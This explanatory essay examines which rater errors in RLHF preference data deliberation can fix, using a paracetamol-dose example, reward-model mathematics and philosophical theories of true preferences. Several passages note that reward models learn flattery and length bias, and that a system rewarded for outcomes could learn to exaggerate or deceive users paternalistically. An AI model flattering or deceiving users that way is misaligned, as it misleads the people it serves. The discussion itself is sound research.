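# Which errors in human preference data deliberation can correct and which it cannot

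## How raters produce preference data and how deliberation enters

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a person judged better, or the scores the person gave them. Developers of language models use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model towards the answers people would probably prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes RLHF as a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A designer ordinarily writes the rule that computes the reward, but RLHF takes the reward from human feedback because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. As early as 2011, two research groups independently proposed that a program could infer its objective from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

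The people who make the judgements are called raters, annotators or labellers. Some of their errors arise in recording a judgement, some from influences that should not count, and some from false beliefs or bad reasoning. Deliberation, an old remedy for poor judgement, means weighing reasons before judging, either alone or by exchanging arguments with others. Whether it would help a rater depends a good deal on what the rater's job involves.

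### A rating job in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the fullest public accounts of a preference-rating job. The researchers found raters on two online labour markets. On Mechanical Turk, where workers do small tasks for a fixed price each, they invited workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. On Upwork, they hired people by the hour.

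Raters read a short set of instructions, then wrote their own prompts to the model in a chat window, such as a question, a text to edit or a plan to discuss. The model gave two answers, and the rater marked which was more helpful and honest, and how strongly, on a scale from A to B. The conversation continued from the chosen answer, and a typical one yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, called red-teaming, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer. The first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming.

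Bai and colleagues removed much of the detail in those ratings before training. They dropped every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest degree of preference, and counted all the rest as wins of equal weight.

Bai and colleagues also left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to workers' intuitions, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, closely checked dataset. In a longer page of instructions, they warned workers that the model invents facts, websites and statistics, and asked them to check claims that looked reasonable. As they expected, workers did little checking. Workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, even though these are probably among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

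Pay may have contributed to this. Anthropic tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage and added bonuses when technical trouble slowed people down. But Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons that the regular group of about 30 raters made in a given week, were paid by the task. This rewarded quick conversations, so any step that asks raters to stop and think has to account for that incentive.

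Managers usually check quality by scoring each worker against "golden" labels, which researchers produce by carefully rating a small sample. Anthropic's researchers instead judged the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. They guessed that people who write well also judge answers well. They also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, partly because authors who raised harder topics drew more disagreement. The closest the work came to deliberation was a chat channel where the researchers gave the regular raters guidance and discussed difficult cases with them.

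### What had changed by 2026

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how much rating work has changed. Two specialist firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters working in other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters no longer wrote the prompts, which came from collections of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 supplied the answers.

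Raters worked from guidelines several pages long. Each rater scored both answers on five scales (correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness) and justified the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The rater then compared the two answers on a six-point scale that did not allow ties and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. Raters could use a search engine but not a chatbot. Three to five people rated each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. They describe the firms' pay policies but give no figures. Scale AI sets rates by skill, project and local living costs, and Translated pays active raters at least their local minimum wage.

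Even with these procedures, the ratings seem to have depended on which firm supplied the raters. Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's tended to report slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the firms trained their raters differently or Translated's raters saw easier prompts, but there isn't enough data to tell which.

Developers buy such work in bulk. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who has commissioned human data for model training, writes that a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. He adds that much of the early data is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while Lambert puts a comparison by an AI model at under one cent.

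AI feedback spread fast at that price, and Lambert calls it the default in *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book. Developers also use two other substitutes. When software can check an answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, they reward correctness directly. When it can't, they may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt, and have a model grade answers against it. For a request to plan a museum exhibit, the criteria might include using exactly five artifacts and creating a sense of mystery.

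Human preferences still matter for questions that automatic checks can't settle, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that "preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." Leading developers guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research suggests sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to machines. This division of labour leaves less room for discussion to improve ratings, because automatic checks have taken over many of the cases in which one rater could simply show another the right answer. Even so, a long answer on any subject still contains factual claims that could be wrong.

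Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI feedback is less noisy but more biased. "Low" must mean low relative to AI feedback, because the same textbook lists biases that models pick up from raters, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. The difference between noise and bias matters a great deal once the ratings are used for training.

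### From choices to a reward model

During training, a language model produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how raters would score an answer. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the numbers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in two steps. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the probability that a judge prefers A to B equal A's share of the two strengths combined. Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that r can be any number, positive or negative. The result is

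P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The probability that A wins depends only on d, the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100.

Training runs this in reverse, starting from recorded choices and adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln P. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total penalty and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so each vote for B pulls the scores closer together. After the scores settle, reinforcement learning steers the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a constraint that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

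The formula treats the 27 votes for B as random noise. It gives exactly the chance that A wins if the rater perceives each answer's quality as its true score plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. The errors are drawn independently for each answer in each comparison, always from the same bell-like curve (a Gumbel distribution). They therefore do not systematically favor either answer, and they do not depend on who is rating, how long the answer is or what the rater believes. With enough comparisons, the noise averages out.

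Different causes can produce the same split in preference data. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose response B and 30 choose A. All 100 may prefer B, with 30 choosing A by mistake. Or 70 may like detail and 30 brevity, and each would choose the same way again. Or A may be correct, and 70 raters believed a confidently worded false claim in B. In all three cases, the fitted score for B is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the score for A. Recruiting another thousand raters from the same pool would make that estimate more precise, but it would not remove an error that most raters share.

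A reward model can accurately predict which answers raters prefer and still be wrong about which answers are better. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was very well calibrated: the gap between two answers' scores matched how often workers preferred the higher-scoring one. Yet a model from the same project gave a much higher score to a fluent, subtly wrong account of American presidential elections than to an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers wrote that pair by hand, and it was unlike the training data, so it is weak evidence about the workers, but it does show that a wrong answer can get a high score.

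Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the formula was developed for matching players in games, and that it remained unclear whether it was suitable for turning sparse comparisons of text into rewards. Lambert adds that people's preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that no single list of scores can represent circular preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how standard reward models handle disagreement, using two datasets with several raters per pair. The models predicted similar gaps in reward between the two responses whether raters agreed or disagreed, even when trained on every individual vote rather than only the majority's.

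### How often raters agree

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, which Bai and colleagues call poor; choosing at random would give 50%. *TaP* (2025), which covers automated generation of preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among human raters on a sample of 300 prompts and gives 60 to 75% as the range for comparison. OpenAI screened applicants for agreement when hiring raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), applicants who matched the designers' own choices less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. That policy makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, but if raters are there to speak for the public, it excludes some of the people whose views are wanted.

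Other studies report Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with the contested pairs still included. Raters were really split over which answer was better in more than 30% of pairs across the two datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded the pairs that still diverged. They credit recruitment, supervision and filtering together for the high agreement. How much each contributed is unknown, but filtering out disagreement raises kappa on its own.

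Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

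Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite of two options 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two such raters with identical favourites will agree with each other at the same rate. An agreement rate in the sixties could therefore come from raters who share one view but express it carelessly, or from steady raters who want different things. A high rate does not prove much either, since people can agree on a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many recorded responses express no preference at all.

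### Four ways to add deliberation

In a deliberative rating protocol, raters reflect on, justify or discuss their judgments before they give a final rating. Most protocols are variations on one of four designs.

In private reflection, the rater works alone, listing considerations, answering prompts about trade-offs or writing a justification before rating. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model interview the rater, on the theory that people facing a new situation form their preferences by reflecting rather than already having them. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), participants rank four answers to a contentious request and describe the ideal answer and the factors that ought to govern it. They then explore other readings of the request and may revise what they wrote. HelpSteer3's raters had to give short reasons for their ratings,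 but this is at most a minimal form of reflection, because a person can choose first and find a reason afterwards.

Raters can exchange written reasons with each other without being present at the same time. Each rater judges and writes an argument, reads an argument for another answer, and judges again. MicroTalk, an earlier system for crowd workers, used a single round of this kind. Raters cannot reply to the arguments they read, so an argument that doesn't address the reader's actual difficulty goes uncorrected.

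Live small-group discussion removes that limitation. *Cicero* (2018) had crowd workers talk in real time, so they could answer each other's points over several turns. The rule for how a group finishes also changes the data. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants chose the statement they believed and stated their confidence, then read a debate and chose again. After that, some groups talked freely, some had to reach consensus, and some voted without talking. Free discussion ended in a separate final judgement from each person, whereas consensus and voting produced one for the group. This difference matters considerably for a reward model, because a forced consensus erases any disagreement that survived the discussion, whether or not anyone was in error.

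In a facilitated assembly, the most elaborate arrangement, organisers recruit participants to resemble a population, send them briefing materials, seat them in moderated groups, often let them question experts, and survey their opinions before and after. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose using public deliberation to steer both institutions and AI systems, which they call "deliberative alignment". OpenAI uses the same name for a different method, in which a model reasons over a written policy before it answers.

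An assembly could not work through the 40,000 pairs of responses in a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference. It could more plausibly contribute to the instructions and rubrics that other raters use to judge which response is better.

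## Three kinds of error and the standards that make them errors

Whether any of these protocols would help depends on what went wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult can safely take in a day. One answer gives the usual limit of four grams, or eight 500 mg tablets, in a single plain sentence. The other is a page long and confident in tone, explains how the drug works, and gives the limit as six grams, which is too much. Three raters, Anna, Ben and Clara, all mark the long answer as better.

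Anna noticed the wrong dose and would have told a friend to follow the short answer. But on the form she had to choose the "better" answer, which she took to mean "more thorough". This is measurement bias, a systematic gap between a rater's judgement and the rating recorded in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues give a similar example, in which "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Measurement bias can also come from the choice of raters. If a firm hires only people who enjoy long answers, the data will misrepresent the public even if every rater reports their judgement perfectly.

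Ben understood the question but didn't know the limit, and the confident tone and tidy layout persuaded him. He was influenced by a normatively irrelevant factor, which is something that affects a judgement but shouldn't count under the standard in use. Clara understood the question and ignored the tone, but she misremembered the limit as six grams, so the short answer looked needlessly strict to her. Her choice rests on faulty information or reasoning, which covers false beliefs, missing beliefs and bad inferences. She would have made the same kind of error if she had known the limit was four grams but miscounted the tablets.

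Anna made her error when recording her judgement, Ben made his when something swayed his judgement, and Clara's came from the belief underlying hers. But their three entries in the dataset are identical, and each trains the reward model equally strongly to favour the long answer.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher could tell the three raters apart by changing the task. The first change is to ask a clearer question, "Which answer would be safer for this person to follow?" Anna switches to the short answer, because she already thought it was safer. Ben and Clara still choose the long one.

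The second change is a matched rewrite, in which the researcher keeps the clear question but swaps the two doses. The long, confident answer now gives four grams and the short, plain one gives six. Ben picks the long answer again and is right by luck. Clara picks the short answer because it gives six grams, which she believes is correct. Anna picks the long one because it gives the correct dose.

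For the third change, the researcher goes back to the original pair and shows everyone the leaflet from the packet. Clara switches at once, but Ben's response is harder to predict.

| Rater | Original task | Clearer question | Clearer question, doses swapped | Clearer question, original doses, leaflet shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (misread "better") | long | short | long | short |
| Ben (swayed by tone) | long | long | long | short if tone stood in for knowledge, otherwise long |
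| Clara (believed six grams) | long | long | short | short |

The order of the changes matters. If the researcher had swapped the doses under the original vague question, Anna would have chosen the long answer both times for its thoroughness and looked exactly like Ben.

Unlike these three, real raters often change their favourite answer when nothing in the task has changed, so a single switch by one rater proves very little. To estimate how much each cause contributes, a researcher would need to assign many raters at random to the original or the altered task and compare how many in each group chose each answer. The comparison would not show which cause explained any particular rater's switch.

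Asking the same question twice is a common check on reliability, but it would not detect Anna's error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" answers consistently and expresses a real preference, but about something the researcher did not mean to measure. They suggest asking raters how they understand the criteria, or using statistical tests to find questions that work differently in different groups.

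Supplying the fact also has limits, since a rater may distrust the leaflet, and many questions have no leaflet. A researcher can then ask what the rater would prefer if the belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, call this a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because a rater's existing views can influence the hypothetical answer too.

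### Borderline cases

Ben is the hardest of the three to classify. He may have taken the confident tone as evidence that the writer probably knew the subject, in which case his mistake was an inference. Kazeev and Phan note that raters working outside their expertise use fluency, confidence and length as proxies for quality. If confident answers were usually right, this would be a sensible habit that happened to fail here. Or Ben may have inferred nothing and simply liked the polish. The leaflet helps to separate the two explanations, because a rater who relied on tone for lack of knowledge can stop doing so once he has the knowledge.

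Flattery can affect a rating in several ways at once. Suppose the long answer opens by praising the user for asking a careful question. In a job like Anthropic's in 2022, where raters wrote their own prompts, that praise goes to the rater. It may raise the rating directly, or it may make the rater trusting enough to miss the wrong dose, in which case an irrelevant influence produces a false belief. A rater might also think that a worried person deserves some warmth, and that is not an error. According to Kazeev and Phan, people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when correction threatens their identity or status, but also say that honesty is among the qualities they value most in an AI system. That more general opinion is the main reason to treat their preference for agreement as an error.

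Framing, or presenting the same facts in different words, can belong to any of the three kinds. Some raters may take "which is better?" and "which is less harmful?" as separate questions, so the difference in their answers is a measurement problem. Others may take them as the same question but think harder about risk when they see the word "harmful", and the word is then an irrelevant influence. If a surgeon says that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die, the patient may infer that the surgeon recommends it. This is an inference about facts, and it may be correct.

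Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take framing effects as evidence that people often form a preference while answering, so that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." If they are right, some raters had no earlier judgement that they could misreport, so the definition of measurement bias that fits Anna does not apply to these raters.

### When no one has made a mistake

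A fourth rater, David, has no opinion about the two answers and clicks on the long one because the form requires a choice. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning a response from someone who has no view on the question. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question were only weakly related from one interview to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues place non-attitudes at the no-signal end of a four-part classification of ratings. They add that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey includes "I don't know" as an option. A scale without ties, like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, doesn't let raters like David report that they have no opinion.

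Across the tests above, David's choices would follow neither the dose nor the tone. Discussion might well give him an opinion, but it would be a new one rather than a correction of an old one.

Other raters have firm opinions that differ. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A reply should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but raters may rank these aims differently. Some will favour a reply that mentions diabetes and brain tumours as possible causes, and others a soothing suggestion to see a doctor. This is genuine disagreement, a difference that remains when neither rater is making an error.

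The facts matter even here, because one reply in the example tells the user that they are perfectly healthy, which nobody could know from two symptoms. A rater might choose that reply to reassure the user, or because they believe it. If they still prefer it after learning that it has no basis, they are expressing a priority, and a developer can then ask whether that priority is acceptable.

### Informed and considered preferences

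So far the example has assumed that tone shouldn't sway Ben, but his choices alone can't establish this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model of imperfect choice in AI research. In this model, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is how much the person values c and β measures how reliably they pick what they value. With two options and β set to 1, this is the formula from the previous section that turns choices into scores.

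Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every prediction the same, because (−β) × (−U) = βU. A rater who values the long answer and tends to pick what he values produces the same data as a rater who values the short answer and tends to pick what he dislikes. The second description is absurd, but the choices do not rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Separating preferences from errors requires an assumption about people, or a standard for how they should choose.

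The economist John Harsanyi proposed one such standard in 1977. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful possible reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Clara's preference for the long answer is manifest but not true, because learning one fact would remove it. Ben's probably isn't true either. Anna's underlying preference meets the standard, and only her report of it is misleading. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so a preference could be fully informed and carefully reasoned and still not count.

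A deliberative protocol can be seen as a modest attempt to find people's true preferences by giving them facts, time and a calm setting. The result is still a manifest preference, though one formed under somewhat better conditions.

The philosopher John Rawls set a standard that is easier to apply. In a 1951 paper on decision-making in ethics, and again in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he identified considered judgements mainly by the circumstances in which people make them. He excluded judgements people make when they are upset, frightened or hesitant, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The 1951 paper also required a careful inquiry into the facts. Rawls was writing about moral judgements, but his conditions apply fairly easily to rating work, and much of that work meets them poorly. For example, a worker paid by the task earns more by spending less time checking a dose. Dropping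 the weakest preferences, as Anthropic did, only loosely resembles excluding hesitant judgements, because a rater can be certain that two answers are almost equally good.

Other philosophers built theories of value on an idea like Harsanyi's. On these full-information accounts, what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything relevant. Richard Brandt (1979) tested desires by whether they would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are.

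David Sobel objected in 1994 that full information would have to include knowing what it is like to live each possible life, and that one mind may be unable to hold all of that knowledge. Someone who has sampled many ways of living cannot also know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, unaware of the alternatives. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who absorbed so much would become a very different person, and it is unclear why that person's wishes should have authority over yours.

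These objections barely affect the paracetamol question, because Clara needs one number and reading it won't change who she is. They are much more serious for a rater comparing two pieces of advice about leaving a marriage or a monastery, because no leaflet could contain the missing information.

### Which choices to discard

Economists met the same difficulty when experiments showed that seemingly trivial details change what people buy and save. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice by its options and its ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant. They rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and leave the two unranked if the person's choices conflict. They do this without imagining a perfectly informed chooser.

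Bernheim and Rangel then reduce the number of conflicts by discarding suspect choices. A choice is suspect if there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, whether through inattention, poor memory, a bad forecast or a failure to learn from experience. They call a suspect choice a mistake if the person's sound choices contradict it. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right.

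This rule excludes Clara's vote, since a simple test of knowledge would reveal the problem and she chooses differently once she knows the limit. Ben's case depends on how one distinguishes an option from an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, but the moment at which the person chooses would not. By this test, an answer's position on the rater's screen is an ancillary condition, but its tone is part of the answer, and the user will read it too. Unless there is evidence that the tone distracted Ben from the dose, excluding his vote requires a further standard that tone should not count when the question is about a dose.

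In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, someone who reconsiders two conflicting choices and picks one has just made another choice, under its own conditions. Giving that choice priority requires a reason, and looking for the reason in a further choice leads to a regress, since that choice would need a reason too. A rating made after discussion is therefore not better merely because it came later. There is reason to prefer it if the discussion fixed a problem, for example by supplying a missing fact.

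Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, narrows down which judgements need correcting by separating indirect judgements from direct ones. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her judgement about the boxes is indirect, because she wants them only for what is inside, and it is wrong. Her judgement about the fruit is direct, and Bernheim argues that no finding in behavioural economics shows a direct judgement to be mistaken. Clara resembles Norma, because she wants the user to be safe but picked the wrong means. A rater who simply prefers a formal style to a chatty one is making something close to a direct judgement, and on Bernheim's view an analyst who disagrees is only expressing another taste.

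### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Some economists doubt that such corrections have a target. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly. They argue that this assumes each of us has an inner chooser who reasons faultlessly but whose wishes are distorted by ordinary psychology. Psychology does not explain how such a chooser would form its preferences. Slow, reflective thinking cannot simply be treated as this chooser, because it may have developed to support quick, automatic thinking and may be unable to settle every question alone.

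To make the point, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of both and how much he would enjoy each. Suppose these facts do not settle which is better for him all things considered. He still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is in front, and following it would violate no rule of sound reasoning. In that case, perfect reasoning would not remove the influence of the food's position, and Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit to uncover.

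On this view, an inconsistency may not show which choice was the mistake. The paper cites an experiment in which students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference doesn't show that either price is wrong, even though already owning the mug hardly seems a reason to double its value.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work the paper discusses at length, replied that correcting preferences requires no inner chooser. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every one, we have good evidence of what she would prefer if she were thinking clearly. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized. One can also define a corrected preference as the one that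 fits the rest of a person's beliefs and aims, whatever process would produce it. But there may be several ways to make a person's attitudes consistent, and this definition does not specify which one to use.

Bernheim also gives up the idea of true preferences. He thinks people probably weigh the many sides of an experience only when they have to make a choice or give an answer. His framework doesn't need true preferences because it allows for ambiguity. If someone accepts various prices between $3 and $5 for an object, and none of those choices is suspect, Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. A reward model can't leave the value as a range, because it must give each answer a single number.

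The two sides agree about cases like Clara's. Infante and colleagues accept that households which buy identical electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's opinion. Whether a dose is safe is also independent of opinion. The two sides disagree about questions that have no such external ranking, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. A rater who is swayed by tone on such a question may be in SuperReasoner's position, with no underlying preference to recover.

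### Replacing preferences with standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preferences the foundation of AI alignment. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate account of human values, and treats satisfying them as much as possible as what it means to be rational. They object that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. They also point out that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, places no limit on which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those norms.

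This makes errors easier to define. Clara's rating is wrong because a good medical assistant does not give unsafe doses, whatever Clara might want under ideal conditions. The norms might also let tone count in a conversation about grief but not in a question about tablets. But raters can be wrong about the norms as well, and Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may end up endorsing those values when they negotiate. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train for competence, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They defend those limits by appealing to what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like to meet, so the choice of rules still depends on considered judgement.

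Any standard that overrules people's choices can be criticised as paternalistic. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option), answer that they aim to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues note that this answer depends heavily on calling the original choice a mistake. A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate overrules a real desire for something pleasant. A planner who overrules an adult's desire looks much less paternalistic if the desire can be described as an error.

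The charge of paternalism is more complicated for raters because they choose on behalf of other people. The user would swallow the six grams, so discarding Clara's vote is hardly paternalistic towards her. It becomes paternalistic towards users if developers decide that people who want bluntness, warmth or a direct answer about doses should not have it. The remedy also matters. Rewording the question for Anna or showing Clara the leaflet leaves the judgement with them, while deleting Ben's vote because the developers dislike his reasons replaces his standard with theirs.

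Kazeev and Phan also warn about systems that pursue good outcomes and ignore approval. If exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to take it, a system rewarded for their health would learn to exaggerate. They call paternalism, which deceives people for their own good, the mirror image of flattery, which deceives people to win approval. They would forbid both.

### What the raters are there to do

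Who may set the standard depends on why a developer consults raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles they can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. An error is any departure from what the designers would have said, so the designers can overrule any rater. Discussion is a way to pass on their views. Clara is still wrong, assuming the designers want correct doses. Whether Ben is wrong depends on what the designers think about tone.

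In the evidence role, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something. Coyne places medication doses here, since neither designers nor raters can make a dose safe by preferring it. Discussion may override Clara's first answer if it brings better evidence. But discussion can also destroy evidence. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

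Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether a song lyric is offensive. A rater's first answer is then part of what the developer wants to measure. If a clever argument persuaded everyone in the group that the lyric is harmless, the group would become a worse guide to the community's opinion. Discussion would make sense only if the developer wanted to know what the community would think after hearing the arguments. Coyne also warns against treating agreement between raters as a sign of quality in such cases, because a divided community should produce divided ratings.

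In the authority role, ratings count because of who the raters are. The developer has handed a decision to a random or representative sample of the public, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Members may persuade one another and change their votes. Miscounted votes and a skewed sample are still errors, and if a member holds a false belief, that is a good reason to inform them before the vote. But a developer who discards votes for being mistaken is making the decision itself.

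A single prompt can call for more than one role. Six grams is unsafe however people vote, but a vote could decide whether a chatbot should state doses at all or send people to a pharmacist. Similarly, the winner of the 2020 American presidential election is a fact, but Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a model says who won or declines to answer. He recommends splitting rating work into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions. Ben could then judge the style of the long answer while a pharmacist checked the dose. Someone would still have to decide how much each dimension counts, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises his question about roles again.

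Raters' roles are easy to confuse in practice. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project as treating its crowd workers as sources of evidence. He argues that the chat channel for difficult cases diluted the workers' judgements with the researchers' own, though he allows that the project may have needed the channel. OpenAI's researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, but they had said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, so these conversations served their purpose.

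## What audits of preference data have found

A researcher who could change the task would soon learn why Anna, Ben and Clara all chose the wrong answer about paracetamol. Existing datasets rarely show why raters made a mistake, because most hold one rating per rater for each item and little about the rater's reasons. Auditors therefore look for indirect signs of error: raters who contradict themselves, labels that other people would reverse, and features such as length that raise a score whether or not they improve the answer.

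### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types according to how much they reveal about the rater's values. A non-attitude, like David's, reveals nothing. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. A measurement artefact comes from the rating process, such as when the rater misreads the scale or skips reading the answer. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though it may be a vague one. These types only partly match the three kinds of error.

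| Type of response | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None by the rater, who has no judgement to get wrong; the dataset is wrong to record a preference |
| Constructed preference | Normatively irrelevant factor if wording or order tipped the balance; no error if the rater was torn between considerations that both count |
| Measurement artefact | Measurement bias if the mistakes lean one way; otherwise noise |
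| Genuine preference | None, or faulty information that the rater holds steadily |

Ghafouri and colleagues have no type for ratings based on faulty information or reasoning. They tell the types apart mainly by consistency, meaning whether a rater gives the same answer on another day, under another wording or in another order. These tests can catch careless or undecided raters, but a misinformed rater like Clara would pass all three. She would believe in the six-gram limit every time, so an auditor would classify her rating as a genuine preference.

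### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, which dates from late 2023, people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

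Neither figure counts only rater errors. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 54.9%, for a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with similar prompts. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so that pool may consist largely of different answers to one question, where a 15-point gap in scores would be unremarkable.

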